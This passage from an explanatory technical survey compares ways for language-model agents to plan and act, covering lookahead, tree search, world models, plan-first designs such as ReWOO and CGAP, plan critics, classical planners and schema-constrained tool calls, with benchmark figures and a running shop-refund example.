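*Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* tested the methods on questions about a knowledge graph, a network of facts such as the link from a film to its director, to isolate the way the agent chooses. The agent starts at an entity named in the question and follows one link at a time to find the answer. Each question came with part of the graph, including at least one path to the answer, so missing information could not explain a failure.

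The traps came from the graph and the scoring signal, without reference to any agent's behaviour. A first step counted as a trap if it ranked near the top by its immediate score but made the answer unreachable or much further away, while some other first step kept a valid path open. With Llama 3.1 8B and results averaged over three question sets, the methods compared as follows:

| Method | Chose a trap first | Average step of first error | Recovered after first error |
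|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 55.6% | 1.6 | 5.4% |
| Beam search (width 8) | 71.9% | 2.0 | 11.4% |
| Lookahead (two steps) | 23.6% | 2.8 | 22.4% |
| FLARE | 17.8% | 3.2 | 29.7% |

Beam search chose traps more often than the greedy policy and still answered more questions correctly, so the first step doesn't fully determine whether the answer is correct. Accuracy also changed much less than the trap rate. On ComplexWebQuestions, which has the longer chains of links, two-step lookahead cut the trap rate from 56.3% to 24.7%, but in one of the two agent frameworks tested it raised accuracy only from 46.9% to 52.7%. FLARE reached 58.1% accuracy. Many runs that avoided the trap probably failed later for another reason.

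To test the effect of the first step, the experimenters forced each method's first action. The methods performed about equally well after a correct action, and all of them failed after a trap. The failures are weak evidence that the first choice causes the gap between methods, since a trap by definition cuts off the answer or makes it much harder to reach. The equal performance is better evidence, although it does not fit well with the table, where lookahead also recovers more often from errors.

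FLARE improved results consistently across models. The 8B model with FLARE beat GPT-4o choosing greedily in five of six comparisons and trailed it by 0.1 points in the sixth. FLARE used about 21,000 tokens per question. Among the runs that still failed, a smaller share failed because of wrong early choices, and a larger share failed by going round in circles or stopping too soon.

### Does a model that thinks first still choose greedily?

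The greedy formula describes an agent that scores actions without considering their consequences. Current reasoning models write long passages before they act, and these often contain sentences like "if I exchange the jacket now, I can't exchange the scarf later". A model that uses such a sentence to choose its action is looking ahead, even though its harness is a bare loop.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, tested whether language models use what they write by having them play four-in-a-row on a 4 × 9 board. They turned 9,696 reasoning traces from 14 models into search trees of the moves each trace considered. Models that searched more won more games, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b won more often at high reasoning effort than at medium, with the same weights. But the gain came from considering more first moves. Once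 the analysis controlled for that number, search depth did not predict the win rate.

Chen and colleagues then fitted two simple models of how a player might choose. One passed values back from the deepest positions in the tree, assuming best play by both sides, and the other scored only the position right after the player's own move. The shallow model fitted every language model better. It alone predicted the move correctly on 1,236 turns, compared with 512 for the deep one.

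For three of the models, the researchers also deleted parts of the reasoning and had the model choose again. Deleting everything about the chosen move changed the decision on 32% to 60% of turns. Putting back only the paragraphs about the move and its immediate consequences cut that rate to between 2.5% and 4.5%. Restoring the deeper analysis as well lowered it by at most another 2.1 percentage points.

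This is good evidence that the lookahead a model writes out can differ from the lookahead it uses to choose a move. However, a paragraph about the immediate move may already contain the conclusion of the deeper analysis, in which case deleting the rest would change little. The shallow model of how moves are chosen also counts threats on the board, which is a form of foresight, and the language models that gave more weight to their opponent's threats won more. All of this evidence comes from one board game.

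Training can also build foresight into the step score. In the ALFWorld comparison, an agent trained by reinforcement learning, which thinks before acting but runs no search, succeeded on 77.4% of tasks. FLARE scored only 0.4 percentage points higher. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* shows that choosing without foresight fails in some environments, but it does not show that every agent in a bare loop chooses that way.

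### Trying actions in an environment that can be reset

If the harness can restore the environment to an earlier state, the agent can look ahead without predicting results. It takes an action, reads the real result, and goes back to try another. Code repositories suit this well. According to *TreeFlex* (2026), SWE-Search stores repository states in a tree similar to Git's commits and runs Monte Carlo tree search over them.

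Websites are harder to restore. *Tree Search for Language Model Agents* (2024) returned to an earlier page by resetting the site and replaying the actions, because the browser's back button can lose the scroll position and text typed into forms. Replay is slow, and it fails if the page has changed since.

Dihan, Hashem and colleagues (2025), in *WebOperator*, measured how much this matters on 155 tasks in working copies of websites such as a shop and a forum. All versions used GPT-4o:

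| Version of the agent | Tasks solved | Actions generated per task |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct loop | 47.7% | 9.3 |
| One action at a time, with invalid actions filtered out | 53.5% | 8.7 |
| Several varied candidates per step, no tree search | 54.8% | 25.3 |
| The same with basic tree search | 51.6% | 24.8 |
| Full system | 60.0% | 31.3 |

Basic tree search solved five fewer tasks than the version without it. The full system added better rules for choosing the next branch and a safer way of going back. To go back, it jumps to the nearest page with a stable address, replays the remaining steps in a separate browser tab, and abandons the attempt if the result differs from the stored snapshot. The full system solved 10 more of the 155 tasks than the best single-action version while generating 3.6 times as many actions. Nearly half of its total gain over the ReAct loop came from limiting and filtering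 the actions, which requires no search.

*Agent Alpha* (Tang, Chen and Lan, 2026) reported a larger gain on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in real desktop applications. With GPT-5-mini, its tree search solved 64.3% of tasks, compared with 54.3% for Agent S3, an agent that makes three complete attempts and picks the best. On the tasks each system solved, the search averaged 1,117 seconds and Agent S3 averaged 313, so the two were not compared at equal running time. With GPT-5.2, the search solved 77.3% of tasks, above the benchmark's human score of about 72%.

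The scoring mattered more than the search. A language model scored the candidates from each state together, and success fell to 58.0% when it scored them one by one. Passing back the average score instead of the highest reduced success to 45.4%, well below Agent S3 with no tree. Tang and colleagues explain that the agent needs only one successful path, and that averaging lowers a good path's score when the other paths are poor.

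Choosing the highest-scoring candidate also favors those that the scorer overrates, and the more candidates a search examines, the more likely it is to find one of these. The survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026) warns that additional simulations can lower accuracy when the scorer is imperfect.

### Predicting the result instead

When the harness can't restore the environment, a model can predict what an action would do. A *language world model* takes the instructions *c*, the observations and the actions so far, and generates the next observation. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) writes this as

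*ô*<sub>*t*+1</sub> = *f*(*c*, *o*<sub>≤*t*</sub>, *a*<sub>≤*t*</sub>),

and trains one such model on seven kinds of environment, including terminals, websites and phone apps. The idea is a few years old: WebDreamer, from *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (2024), already used a general language model to imagine the results of clicks. *Seer* (2026) has a narrower simulator for research agents, which predicts only the response to each tool call, and a separate component judges the predictions.

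The harness in *Beyond State Consistency* (2026) has a model propose *K* actions, predicts the next state for each, and asks the model to choose. Each step takes *K* + 2 model calls, so with five candidates it makes seven times as many calls as ReAct. In *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning* (2026), the agent with the paper's world model had the best first-attempt success in both settings of ScienceWorld, a text-based set of science tasks. On ALFWorld, it tied with an agent that had no world model in one setting and did worse in the other.

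Prediction errors compound over a simulated run just as an agent's errors do over a real one. If each predicted step is right 90% of the time, five steps in a row are all correct only 59% of the time, so looking further ahead can make the estimate worse.

Even an exact simulator may not help. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, gave nine models a tool for trying out an action in a copy of the current environment. The tasks were two grid puzzles, indoor navigation and robot manipulation. Average success fell for six models, stayed the same for one, and rose for GPT-5-mini (from 41% to 43%) and GPT-5 (from 47% to 48%). Requiring the models to simulate before acting reduced success further. Some agents kept simulating without making progress, and others used the tool to confirm a guess they had already made.

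In that experiment, the model decided what to simulate and how to use the output. Qian and colleagues suggest simulating several options and comparing them, which a lookahead harness does in code. Their result is therefore a stronger argument against giving the agent a simulator as a tool than against having the harness run the lookahead.

### Actions that cannot be undone

Search in a live environment is difficult when actions have lasting effects. *Web Agents with World Models* (2024) gives the example of an agent that repeatedly buys a non-refundable item. Going back takes computing resources even on a test machine. *ENVS* (2026) sets fixed limits on the number of branches because every branch on OSWorld is a running virtual machine. It uses search only before deployment, to find successful runs for training.

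WebOperator treats an action as safe if it changes only temporary things like an open menu, and as destructive if it changes stored data. Before a click, the harness uses the button's type and label to predict whether the click will be destructive. Afterwards, it checks whether the browser sent a type of request that normally changes server data. Only about 37% of the actions flagged beforehand turned out to be destructive. The search puts off destructive actions and, if it takes one, discards every earlier state and starts a new tree from the current page.

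In the jacket refund from the first section, this rule would delay the return call but would not correct the card number. Trying the call in a copy of the shop's database would not reveal the mistake by itself, because the return tool replies "return requested" for either card. The trial would help only if the scorer compared the card in the new record with the one the customer asked for.

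## Writing a plan before acting

A lookahead agent commits to one action, reads the result and deliberates again. An agent can also decide the order of its steps before it acts. A component called the *planner* sets this order, and another called the *executor* carries out the steps and fills in the concrete tool calls.

Designers use language models for planning in three main ways. The model can write the whole plan for an executor to follow, state only the goals and let a search algorithm find the steps, or propose plans to separate critics that reject the bad ones.

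### Plans written by a model

ReWOO, which Xu and colleagues published in 2023, splits the agent into a planner, a worker and a solver. The planner is a model call that writes every step before any tool runs, and a step can refer to results that don't exist yet. The shop's customer wants order A cancelled unless it has already shipped, and the jacket from order B refunded to the card that paid for it. A plan in this style might be:

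```
#E1 = get_order("A")
#E2 = cancel_order("A")
#E3 = get_order("B")
#E4 = return_items("B", ["jacket"], #E3.paid_with)
```

The worker runs the lines in order and replaces `#E3.paid_with` with the card on order B. The solver, a second model call, reads the results and writes the reply.

This plan avoids the wrong refund because the model chose where to read the card number before it had seen either number, whereas in the bare loop it picked a number with both in its context. But line 2 of the plan is wrong in a new way, because it cancels order A whatever line 1 returns. That does no harm if the shop's cancellation tool refuses shipped orders. If the customer had said "unless the lamp is the blue one", though, the plan would omit the condition and no tool would enforce it.

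LLMCompiler (Kim and colleagues, 2024) has the model write a graph of tool calls and their dependencies. A scheduler starts each call as soon as its inputs are available, so the two `get_order` calls can run at the same time. Another model call then decides whether to answer the customer or write a new plan.

With a fixed plan, the model doesn't reread the whole history before every step, the executor can be a cheaper model, and a person or a program can read the plan before any action runs. A reviewer could spot the missing condition in line 2 while order A is still intact. The drawback is less feedback during execution. According to *Long-Horizon Plan Execution in Large Tool Spaces through Entropy-Guided Branching* (2026), fixing the actions in advance makes them simpler to run but limits correction along the way.

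The textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends the bare loop for exploratory tasks and a written plan for well-defined tasks with known tools. It also describes a hybrid in which the model plans at a high level and runs a reactive loop inside each step. In the shop example, the plan would be "deal with order A, then return the jacket", and the loop for order A would read the order's status before cancelling.

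### Running a whole plan with no model in between

Code can restore some of the lost feedback. Enabe (2026), in *Profile-Then-Reason*, built an agent that makes no model call between tool calls:

1. A model call writes the workflow, a confidence score, its assumptions, the points where the plan is fragile, and rules for adapting it.
2. Code computes a risk score and decides whether to switch the adaptation rules on.
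3. Code runs the tools. It fills in arguments from earlier results, changes or skips steps where a rule applies, and retries failed calls with modified arguments.
4. Code scores the run, starting from 1 and subtracting for failures, empty or thin outputs, and each adaptation rule that fired.
5. If the score is too low or a step failed outright, a model call rewrites the workflow and the code runs it. This happens at most once.
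6. A final model call writes the answer.

The agent therefore makes two model calls however many tools it uses, plus one for a repair and possibly another if the first workflow does not parse. In the shop example, a rule that skips line 2 when order A is not pending would restore the customer's condition. This works because the model can foresee that case. The score in step 4 covers only the structure of the run, so a refund to the wrong card, which raises no error, would get full marks.

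Enabe compared this agent with a ReAct loop on six question sets, using four models from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5.4 and two Wikipedia tools. The figures are differences in exact-match accuracy, averaged over the four models:

| Question set | Difference from ReAct (points) | Models for which Profile-Then-Reason did better |
|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open (real Google queries) | +29.2 | 4 of 4 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | +26.5 | 4 of 4 |
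| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | +12.9 | 3 of 4 |
| StrategyQA (yes/no, several facts) | +7.0 | 3 of 4 |
| AQuA-RAT (algebra) | −12.0 | 1 of 4 |
| HotpotQA (linked articles) | −13.2 | 1 of 4 |

The total cost was about 12% lower, at $6.29 compared with $7.12. However, each result comes from one run of 50 questions, and Enabe warns that differences below about ten points may be noise. The large gains also come partly from a weak baseline. The ReAct loop with Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0% on NQ-Open, which is hard to believe for that model. Exact matching gives no credit for a right answer in the wrong form, so formatting probably explains part of the gap.

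The loss on HotpotQA is easier to explain by the design. To find the university that a film's director attended, an agent must first identify the director. If a tool returns only the name, a reference can pass it to the next step. But a Wikipedia search returns a passage, and the name has to be extracted from it. Unlike the ReAct loop, Profile-Then-Reason has no model call at that point.

### When to revise a plan

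Most practical designs let the agent revise its plan, so they need a rule for when to revise and how much to change. Frequent revision takes a lot of compute and may gain little. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026) compared four triggers for replanning in an agent that works alongside a partner. In one setting, replanning every ten steps produced 43 new plans per episode, replanning whenever the partner finished something or picked up a relevant item produced 169, and letting a separate model call decide produced 119. An agent that replanned only when the partner's behaviour contradicted its expectations made 2.0 new plans per episode and earned a similar reward (1533, against 1480 to 1510 for the others).

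Once something has broken, the agent can repair the plan, write a fresh one or give up. Tewari (2026), in *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, derives a threshold for this choice. Let *d* be the share of the remaining steps that the damage affects, counting every step that depends on a broken one. Repair beats a fresh plan when

*c*<sub>P</sub> − *c*<sub>R</sub>(*d*) − Δ(*d*) + σ*n*(δ<sub>P</sub> − δ<sub>R</sub>(*d*)) > 0.

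Here *c*<sub>P</sub> and *c*<sub>R</sub> are the costs of a fresh plan and of a repair, and Δ is how much worse the repaired plan is than a fresh one. The plan has *n* steps left, of which a fresh plan changes a share δ<sub>P</sub> and a repair changes a share δ<sub>R</sub>. Each changed step imposes a cost σ on people or programs that were relying on the old plan. As the damage *d* grows, repair costs more and gives a worse result, so the left side falls and crosses zero at most once.

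Suppose making a fresh plan takes 4 units of effort. Repairing a plan when a fraction *d* of it is damaged takes 6*d* units, and the repaired plan is worse than a fresh one by the equivalent of 2*d* units. If nobody relies on the old plan, repair is better when less than half of it is damaged. Now suppose 20 steps remain, a fresh plan would change 70% of them, a repair would change 70% × *d*, and each change makes 0.2 units of extra work for someone relying on the old plan. Repair is then better when less than 63% of the plan is damaged. If even the best fresh plan, after subtracting the planning effort and extra work, is worth less than handing the task to a person, the agent should never replan. It should repair light damage and otherwise hand over the task.

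The dependencies between a plan's steps determine how much of the plan a failure affects. If each step in a 20-step plan depends on the one before, a failure at a random step affects 10.5 steps on average, including the failed one. If the plan consists of four independent chains of five steps, the average is three. The shop's plan has two short chains. If the cancellation fails because order A has already shipped, the agent can drop that step and continue with the jacket return, which doesn't depend on the cancellation.

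Language models make it easy to write a new plan, which pushes *c*<sub>P</sub> towards zero. In the limit, only the σ term is left in favour of repair, so the only reason to keep an old plan is that somebody depends on it, such as a customer who has approved the steps.

Tewari tested the formulas numerically but not on agents. The nearest evidence Tewari cites is a 2026 benchmark by Yuan and colleagues, in which travel-planning agents had to handle disruptions. Full replanning, repair of part of the plan's hierarchy and local edits each did best under some conditions. Full replanning changed six to nine itinerary slots, and repair changed one or two.

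### Leaving the search to a classical planner

Research on automated planning is much older than language models, and its algorithms work on formal descriptions. The standard notation, the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), describes each action by its *preconditions*, the facts that must hold before the action can run, and its *effects*, the facts that the action makes true or false. For example, the preconditions for driving a truck from Paris to London are that the truck is in Paris and that a road connects the cities. The effects are that the truck is in London and no longer in Paris. A PDDL task also includes the starting facts and the goal, and a *classical planner* searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the starting facts to the goal.

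In LLM+P (Liu and colleagues, 2023), a language model translates a problem from ordinary language into PDDL and a classical planner solves it. This works for a puzzle that comes with a complete description. It works poorly for the shop because the planner would need the status of order A and the card on order B as starting facts, and the agent learns these only by calling tools.

Shrestha, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* (CGAP), get round this by planning over which values the agent has, without regard to what the values are. Their example is a request for the weather in Paris and Nice on Monday and in Nice on Tuesday. Code first turns the tool catalog into planning actions by reading the names of each tool's inputs and outputs:

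| Action | Precondition: the agent has | Effect: the agent gains |
|---|---|---|
| `lookup_city` | a city | coordinates |
| `resolve_date` | a day | a calendar date |
| `forecast` | coordinates and a date | a forecast |

This step doesn't use a model. The code matches one tool's output to another's input only if their names are identical after a fixed clean-up, so "lat" and "latitude" don't match unless the clean-up treats them as the same. If a tool has no declared outputs, the code guesses them from the tool's name or documentation.

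A model then reads the request and lists one goal per result the user wants, here three forecasts. The search starts from the set of facts {city, day}. If *s* is the current set and *a* an action whose preconditions *s* contains, the next set is

*s*′ = (*s* \ del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*),

where del(*a*) holds the facts that the action removes and add(*a*) those it adds. The search tries all sequences of one action, then of two, and so on, so the first plan it finds is a shortest one. It gives up after examining 2,048 sets.

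For the weather request, the plan has five actions: one city lookup, one date resolution and three forecasts. The request needs seven calls, because Nice and Tuesday each need their own lookup. The plan omits these two lookups because its facts record that the agent has coordinates, but not which city they are for.

A second model role, the executor, fills the gap. At each decision, it can run the next planned action, insert up to four supporting calls, or stop. After the Paris forecast, no source contains the coordinates of Nice, so the executor inserts a second city lookup, and later a second date resolution. Code accepts an insertion only if the rest of the plan remains valid, and only the search can change the order of the three forecasts. The code can't check whether an insertion is useful, so it would also accept a pointless second lookup of Paris.

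The executor cites a source for each argument instead of writing the value itself. The source is either part of the user's message or a field in an earlier tool response, and code copies the value or converts it by a fixed rule. After a forecast arrives, a judge (a model call that acts as a verifier) compares the tool call with the request. A goal counts as complete only if the judge finds support for it.

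Citing sources rules out invented values, but the executor can still use a real value in the wrong place, as the shop request shows. The model would list two goals, the cancellation and the return. The customer has already named order A, so the cancellation has every input it needs, and the search need not put a status check first. In the retail tests, Shrestha and colleagues left the rules on order status to the tools, which refuse to cancel an order that is no longer pending. The return needs a card, and one `get_order` call supplies one, so a single lookup satisfies the plan. If the executor looks up only order A, it can cite that lookup as the source of `card_22`, and the checks before the call would pass. The judge might flag the error afterwards, but the refund would already be on its way.

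### What CGAP gains, and where the gain comes from

Shrestha and colleagues ran CGAP and a plain tool-calling loop on four benchmarks. ToolSandbox has stateful phone tools and ComplexFuncBench has travel requests. The other two are the multi-turn part of BFCL and the retail part of τ²-Bench. The table shows scores in percent with gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI:

| Agent | ToolSandbox | ComplexFuncBench | BFCL multi-turn | τ²-Bench retail |
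|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain loop | 52.3 | 47.6 | 34.0 | 47.4 |
| Plain loop with self-checks | 57.1 | 50.8 | 37.0 | 51.8 |
| ReWOO, adapted | 54.1 | 46.4 | 33.5 | 44.7 |
| LLMCompiler, adapted | 54.2 | 40.4 | 21.0 | 30.7 |
| CGAP with a model-written plan | 64.4 | 53.6 | 42.0 | 53.5 |
| CGAP with search | 81.2 | 58.0 | 52.0 | 61.4 |

On every benchmark except ToolSandbox, a task counts as solved if at least two of three runs succeed, so the scores are not comparable to those on public leaderboards. CGAP used 1.3 to 1.6 times as many tokens as the plain loop. The self-checking loop had a similar budget and gained only 3.0 to 6.1 points, so extra computation alone explains little of the difference.

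Neither of the older plan-first designs clearly beat the plain loop. ReWOO, which was designed to save tokens, stayed within 2.7 points of the loop and used 14% to 26% fewer tokens on the three benchmarks with published counts. LLMCompiler scored lower than the plain loop on every benchmark except ToolSandbox, often because the model wrote invalid plans or wrong arguments. Both designs needed changes to run on these benchmarks, and Shrestha and colleagues acknowledge that another adaptation of LLMCompiler might do better. They also ran its calls one at a time, so the tests couldn't show its speed advantage.

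To measure how much CGAP's search contributes, one experiment replaced it with a single model call. The model received the same facts, actions and goals as the search and returned an ordered list of actions. Code checked the list and allowed one correction, and a second invalid list ended the turn. Everything else stayed the same. On τ²-Bench retail, CGAP with a model-written plan scored about 6 points above the plain loop, and using the search instead added another 8.

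Search helped some models more than others. It added 4.4 to 16.8 points with gpt-oss-20b and 5 to 12 with Qwen3-32B. With GPT-5 mini the difference ranged from −0.1 to 4.8 points, and only the ToolSandbox gain was clearly above zero. Invalid plans ended 23% of turns with gpt-oss-20b, 19% with Qwen3-32B and 4% with GPT-5 mini. Allowing only one correction accounts for some of the gap, but search still led by 9.8 points on tasks where the model never wrote an invalid plan, though those tasks aren't a random sample.

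CGAP as a whole also helped GPT-5 mini less, raising its score by 5.1 to 13.9 points depending on the measure (from 64.9% to 73.7% on τ²-Bench retail). All three models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so frontier models may gain even less.

A simpler algorithm did nearly as well as the search. It works backward from each goal to the tools that supply its inputs and ignores facts that actions remove. With gpt-oss-20b it scored within about three points of the search on every benchmark. It fell clearly behind only on the ToolSandbox tasks where one setting blocks another, such as a low-battery mode that the agent must turn off before it can enable Wi-Fi. On those tasks the search scored 98.4% and the plain loop scored 62.8%. The researchers had written the dependencies into the planner by hand, which gave it an advantage, and the plain loop's score rose to 79.6% when it was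 given the same rules as text.

### Critics that reject a plan

In 2024, Kambhampati and colleagues proposed LLM-Modulo, a different division of labour in which a language model writes a plan and external critics check it for correctness. In the shop, a critic could be a short program that checks that a refund goes to the card on the order being returned. If the model wrote `#E1.paid_with` in the return of order B, the critic would reject the plan before any tool ran, and the model would try again. Such a critic catches only errors that somebody has written a rule for. Some critics prove that a plan complies with a written policy.

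Critics help on problems with many simultaneous constraints, such as the multi-day itineraries in the TravelPlanner benchmark. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reports that GPT-4 produced a fully acceptable plan for 0.6% of the tasks, although it met individual constraints far more often. Stronger reasoning models reached about 10%, and reasoning models with external verifiers and critics reached about 65%.

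It is harder to write rules for the general coherence of a plan. A model might swap `poster.png` and `chart.png` between the tools meant for them, and each step would still look reasonable by itself. In *GNNVerifier*, Hao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a critic to detect such faults. The critic is a graph neural network that takes the plan as a graph, with tool calls as nodes and dependencies as links, and computes each node's representation using those of its neighbours. It outputs a score for the whole plan and a risk for each node and link. If the overall score is low, a language model may replace the tool at a risky node or insert a step at a risky link, and the edit is kept only if the score rises.

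Labelled examples of bad plans are scarce, so Hao and colleagues made their own by damaging correct ones. They swapped a tool for a similar one, deleted intermediate steps, or merged several steps into one. The damaged plans still connected tools with compatible types, so the network could not rely on spotting type errors.

With GPT-4o writing each plan in one go, the share of plans that matched the reference exactly was as follows, in percent:

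| Check on the plan | HuggingFace | Multimedia | DailyLife | UltraTool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.2 | 49.6 | 72.8 | 36.8 |
| The model revises its own plan | 31.2 | 48.4 | 48.2 | 30.8 |
| Code checks links, the model fixes them | 34.8 | 51.6 | 72.8 | 42.4 |
| Graph network | 43.8 | 58.6 | 78.8 | 42.8 |

Plans got worse on all four sets when the model reviewed its own plans with no outside signal. When Hao and colleagues replaced the graph network with one that scored nodes and links separately, accuracy on the HuggingFace set fell to 33.0%, slightly below the accuracy with no check. The score measures agreement with a reference plan, and nobody executed the plans, so a working plan that differed from the reference would count as wrong. The graph network also trained on up to 3,000 reference plans from each benchmark, so some of its advantage may come from learning their conventions.

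### How well models plan by themselves

LLM+P, LLM-Modulo and CGAP all rest partly on the view that language models cannot plan reliably. That view had good evidence in 2023, when models failed on block-stacking puzzles with at most five blocks. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) show in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* that it soon became outdated. They generated 360 new tasks in eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, with up to 477 blocks and plans of more than 1,000 steps. The models received the PDDL files, used no tools, and got credit only for plans that a validation program accepted. In a second version, random strings replaced all the names, so models could not use the meaning of words like "truck".

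| Solver | Tasks solved, normal names | Tasks solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA (classical planner) | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical planner) | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro beat the strongest classical planner on normal names and nearly matched it on random ones. Its reasoning shows that it often recognised four of the domains despite the random names, so memory may have helped there, but it lost only seven tasks in total in the other four. Results varied by domain, and on Rovers, a planning problem about exploration vehicles, Gemini solved 16 of 45 tasks while Scorpion Maidu solved 31. The classical planners ran on a single processor core with a 30-minute limit and often finished in seconds, while the models used orders of magnitude more computing.

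Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, tested whether the plans are also short. In block-stacking tasks with one target block per tower, Gemini 3 Pro found plans of the minimum length with more than 100 target blocks, while the classical planners had difficulty at about 25. However, the planners had only 60 seconds, and the puzzles are easier than they look. The best method is to clear the blocks above each target and then stack the targets, so a one-line formula gives the minimum length. When each tower held two targets, that method was no longer enough. Gemini still solved about 58% of these tasks, but its valid plans were 25% to 35% longer than necessary.

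Translating tasks into PDDL still helps some models. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) tested this on four task sets from PlanBench, an older planning benchmark. With a planner doing the search, GPT-5.4 solved every task in three of the sets and more than 90% in the fourth, far more than it solved alone. GPT-5 mini's average rose from 76.6% to 91.6%. Gemini 3 Flash solved about 97% with or without the planner.

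All these tasks include a complete and correct description of the world, which the shop's agent never has. Planning from ordinary language under many constraints has improved less evenly. *TravelEval* (2026) found that GPT-5 planned trips only slightly better than GPT-4o, while an agent with tools kept more than half of its plans within budget.

A model that can plan may gain little from a separate planning step. *Embo-Harness* (2026), a study of robot manipulation with models of the GPT-6 generation, compared an agent that planned as it went with one that first used a model call to divide the task into subtasks. The extra call did not improve results and made the runs longer.

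## Tool interfaces that restrict what the model can ask for

An agent acts only through the calls its harness accepts, whether or not it has a plan. An interface that accepts fewer wrong calls lowers the error rate without changing the model. The table shows the jacket refund handled through five interfaces, each stricter than the one above it.

| Interface | The refund request | Errors it stops | Errors it still allows |
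|---|---|---|---|
| Free text, searched for a pattern | `Action: return jacket from B to card 22` | none | unreadable requests, misspelled tools, missing or invented details |
| Schema, checked after the model writes | `{"order": "B", "items": ["jacket"], "card": "card_22"}` | missing fields, wrong types, unknown tools | invented order or card numbers |
| Same schema, enforced while the model writes | same | same, with no rejected call | same |
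| Lists of allowed values | same, but the card must be `card_22` or `card_71` | invented numbers | a real card that is the wrong one |
| Narrow tool | `return_to_original_card("B", ["jacket"])` | the wrong card | the wrong order or item, or a return nobody asked for |

Even the narrow tool would accept a return on the wrong order, because a well-typed request can still be the wrong request.

### What a schema catches

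A pattern search fails if the model writes "the card ending in 22" or puts the order after the item. The harness can check calls more reliably against a schema. JSON is a text format for named fields, and a JSON Schema declares which fields an object must have and what each may contain. For the return tool, the order and the card are strings, the items are a list of strings, and all three are required. A tool with a schema like this is a *typed tool*. The harness compares each call with the schema and rejects any that don't match before they reach the shop.

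Albayaydh and colleagues describe an earlier study, ToolScan, that sorted tool-call errors into seven types. A schema check catches four of them: wrong function names, wrong argument names, wrong argument types and invalid formatting. It misses wrong argument values, repeated calls and calls the agent should have made but didn't. The missed errors matter more in τ-bench's retail tasks, where most of GPT-4o's failed runs resulted from wrong arguments or wrong information.

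A schema can also cause errors. When a user's request lacks a required detail, models tend to make up a plausible value instead of asking for it, according to another study that Albayaydh and colleagues cover. If the schema requires a card number as a string and the customer hasn't said which card to use, an invented number can satisfy it. An optional field lets the model omit the number, and an allowed value meaning "ask the customer" lets it indicate that the detail is missing.

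### How constrained decoding works

A schema check after the fact costs a turn each time it rejects a call. *Constrained decoding* prevents the malformed call instead. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each one, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the software turns the scores into probabilities and draws a token. Constrained decoding adds a mask:

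1. The decoder works out which tokens the grammar allows at this point.
2. It sets the score of every other token to minus infinity, which makes its probability zero.
3. It scales up the probabilities of the allowed tokens so that they sum to one.
4. It draws a token and updates its position in the grammar.

If the model has written `{"order": "B", "items":`, only a space or an opening square bracket can follow. The model can't write the bare word "jacket" where the schema requires a list. Each allowed token *s* gets probability *P*(*s*) / *Z*, where *P*(*s*) is its original probability and *Z* is the total probability of all the allowed tokens.

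Checking every token in the vocabulary at each step would be slow. *XGrammar* (2024) tracks the current position in the grammar with a pushdown automaton, a state machine with a stack that records which brackets and fields are still open. For each position, it computes in advance which tokens are always allowed and which never are. Only the few tokens whose validity depends on the surrounding structure need a check at run time.

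Agents also write ordinary prose between calls, and the right grammar depends on which tool the model picks. *XGrammar-2* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) leaves the text unconstrained until the model writes a marker that opens a call to a named tool, then applies only that tool's grammar until the call ends. End-to-end running time stayed within 6% of the time for unconstrained generation.

They also measured accuracy on BFCL, the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard. Figures are percentages:

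| Model | Valid calls, no mask | Correct calls, no mask | Correct calls, mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 22.1 | 6.1 | 32.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 40.7 | 33.1 | 77.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.0 | 59.5 | 80.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 51.9 | 45.6 | 86.4 |

With the mask, every call fitted its schema. The 3-billion-parameter model with a mask beat the 70-billion-parameter model without one, so most of the larger model's failures were format errors. A schema can't prevent the errors that remained, which were 13.6% for the largest model. These models date from 2024, and newer ones make far fewer format errors even without a mask.

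### Does the mask harm reasoning?

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024) raised the worry that strict output formats hurt performance. It found that they can hurt on tasks that need reasoning and help on classification, where they narrow the possible answers. Many researchers attributed the harm to the mask that blocks tokens outside the format. Later experiments separated the mask's effect from that of the prompt, which also changes when a developer asks for JSON.

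Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, tested six open-weight models on mathematics, science and logic puzzles. Accuracy averaged 61.5% for free-form answers, 57.3% when the prompt asked for a format such as JSON or XML, and 55.7% when a mask also enforced the format, so most of the loss came from the request. Letting the model think first, or answer freely and reformat in a second call, recovered most of the loss. Three newer closed models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano) lost little or nothing when the prompt asked for a format. The one large loss with the mask was on mathematics, where GPT-5.4 nano fell 59 points when the mask enforced XML because it wrote placeholder answers instead of calculations. Its JSON results held up. Lee and colleagues caution against applying their findings to function calling, where the constraint encodes part of what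 makes a call correct.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, give a short proof that the mask by itself does no harm. Hold the prompt and the model's reasoning fixed, and let *Y* be the correct answer. With the mask, the chance of writing *Y* becomes

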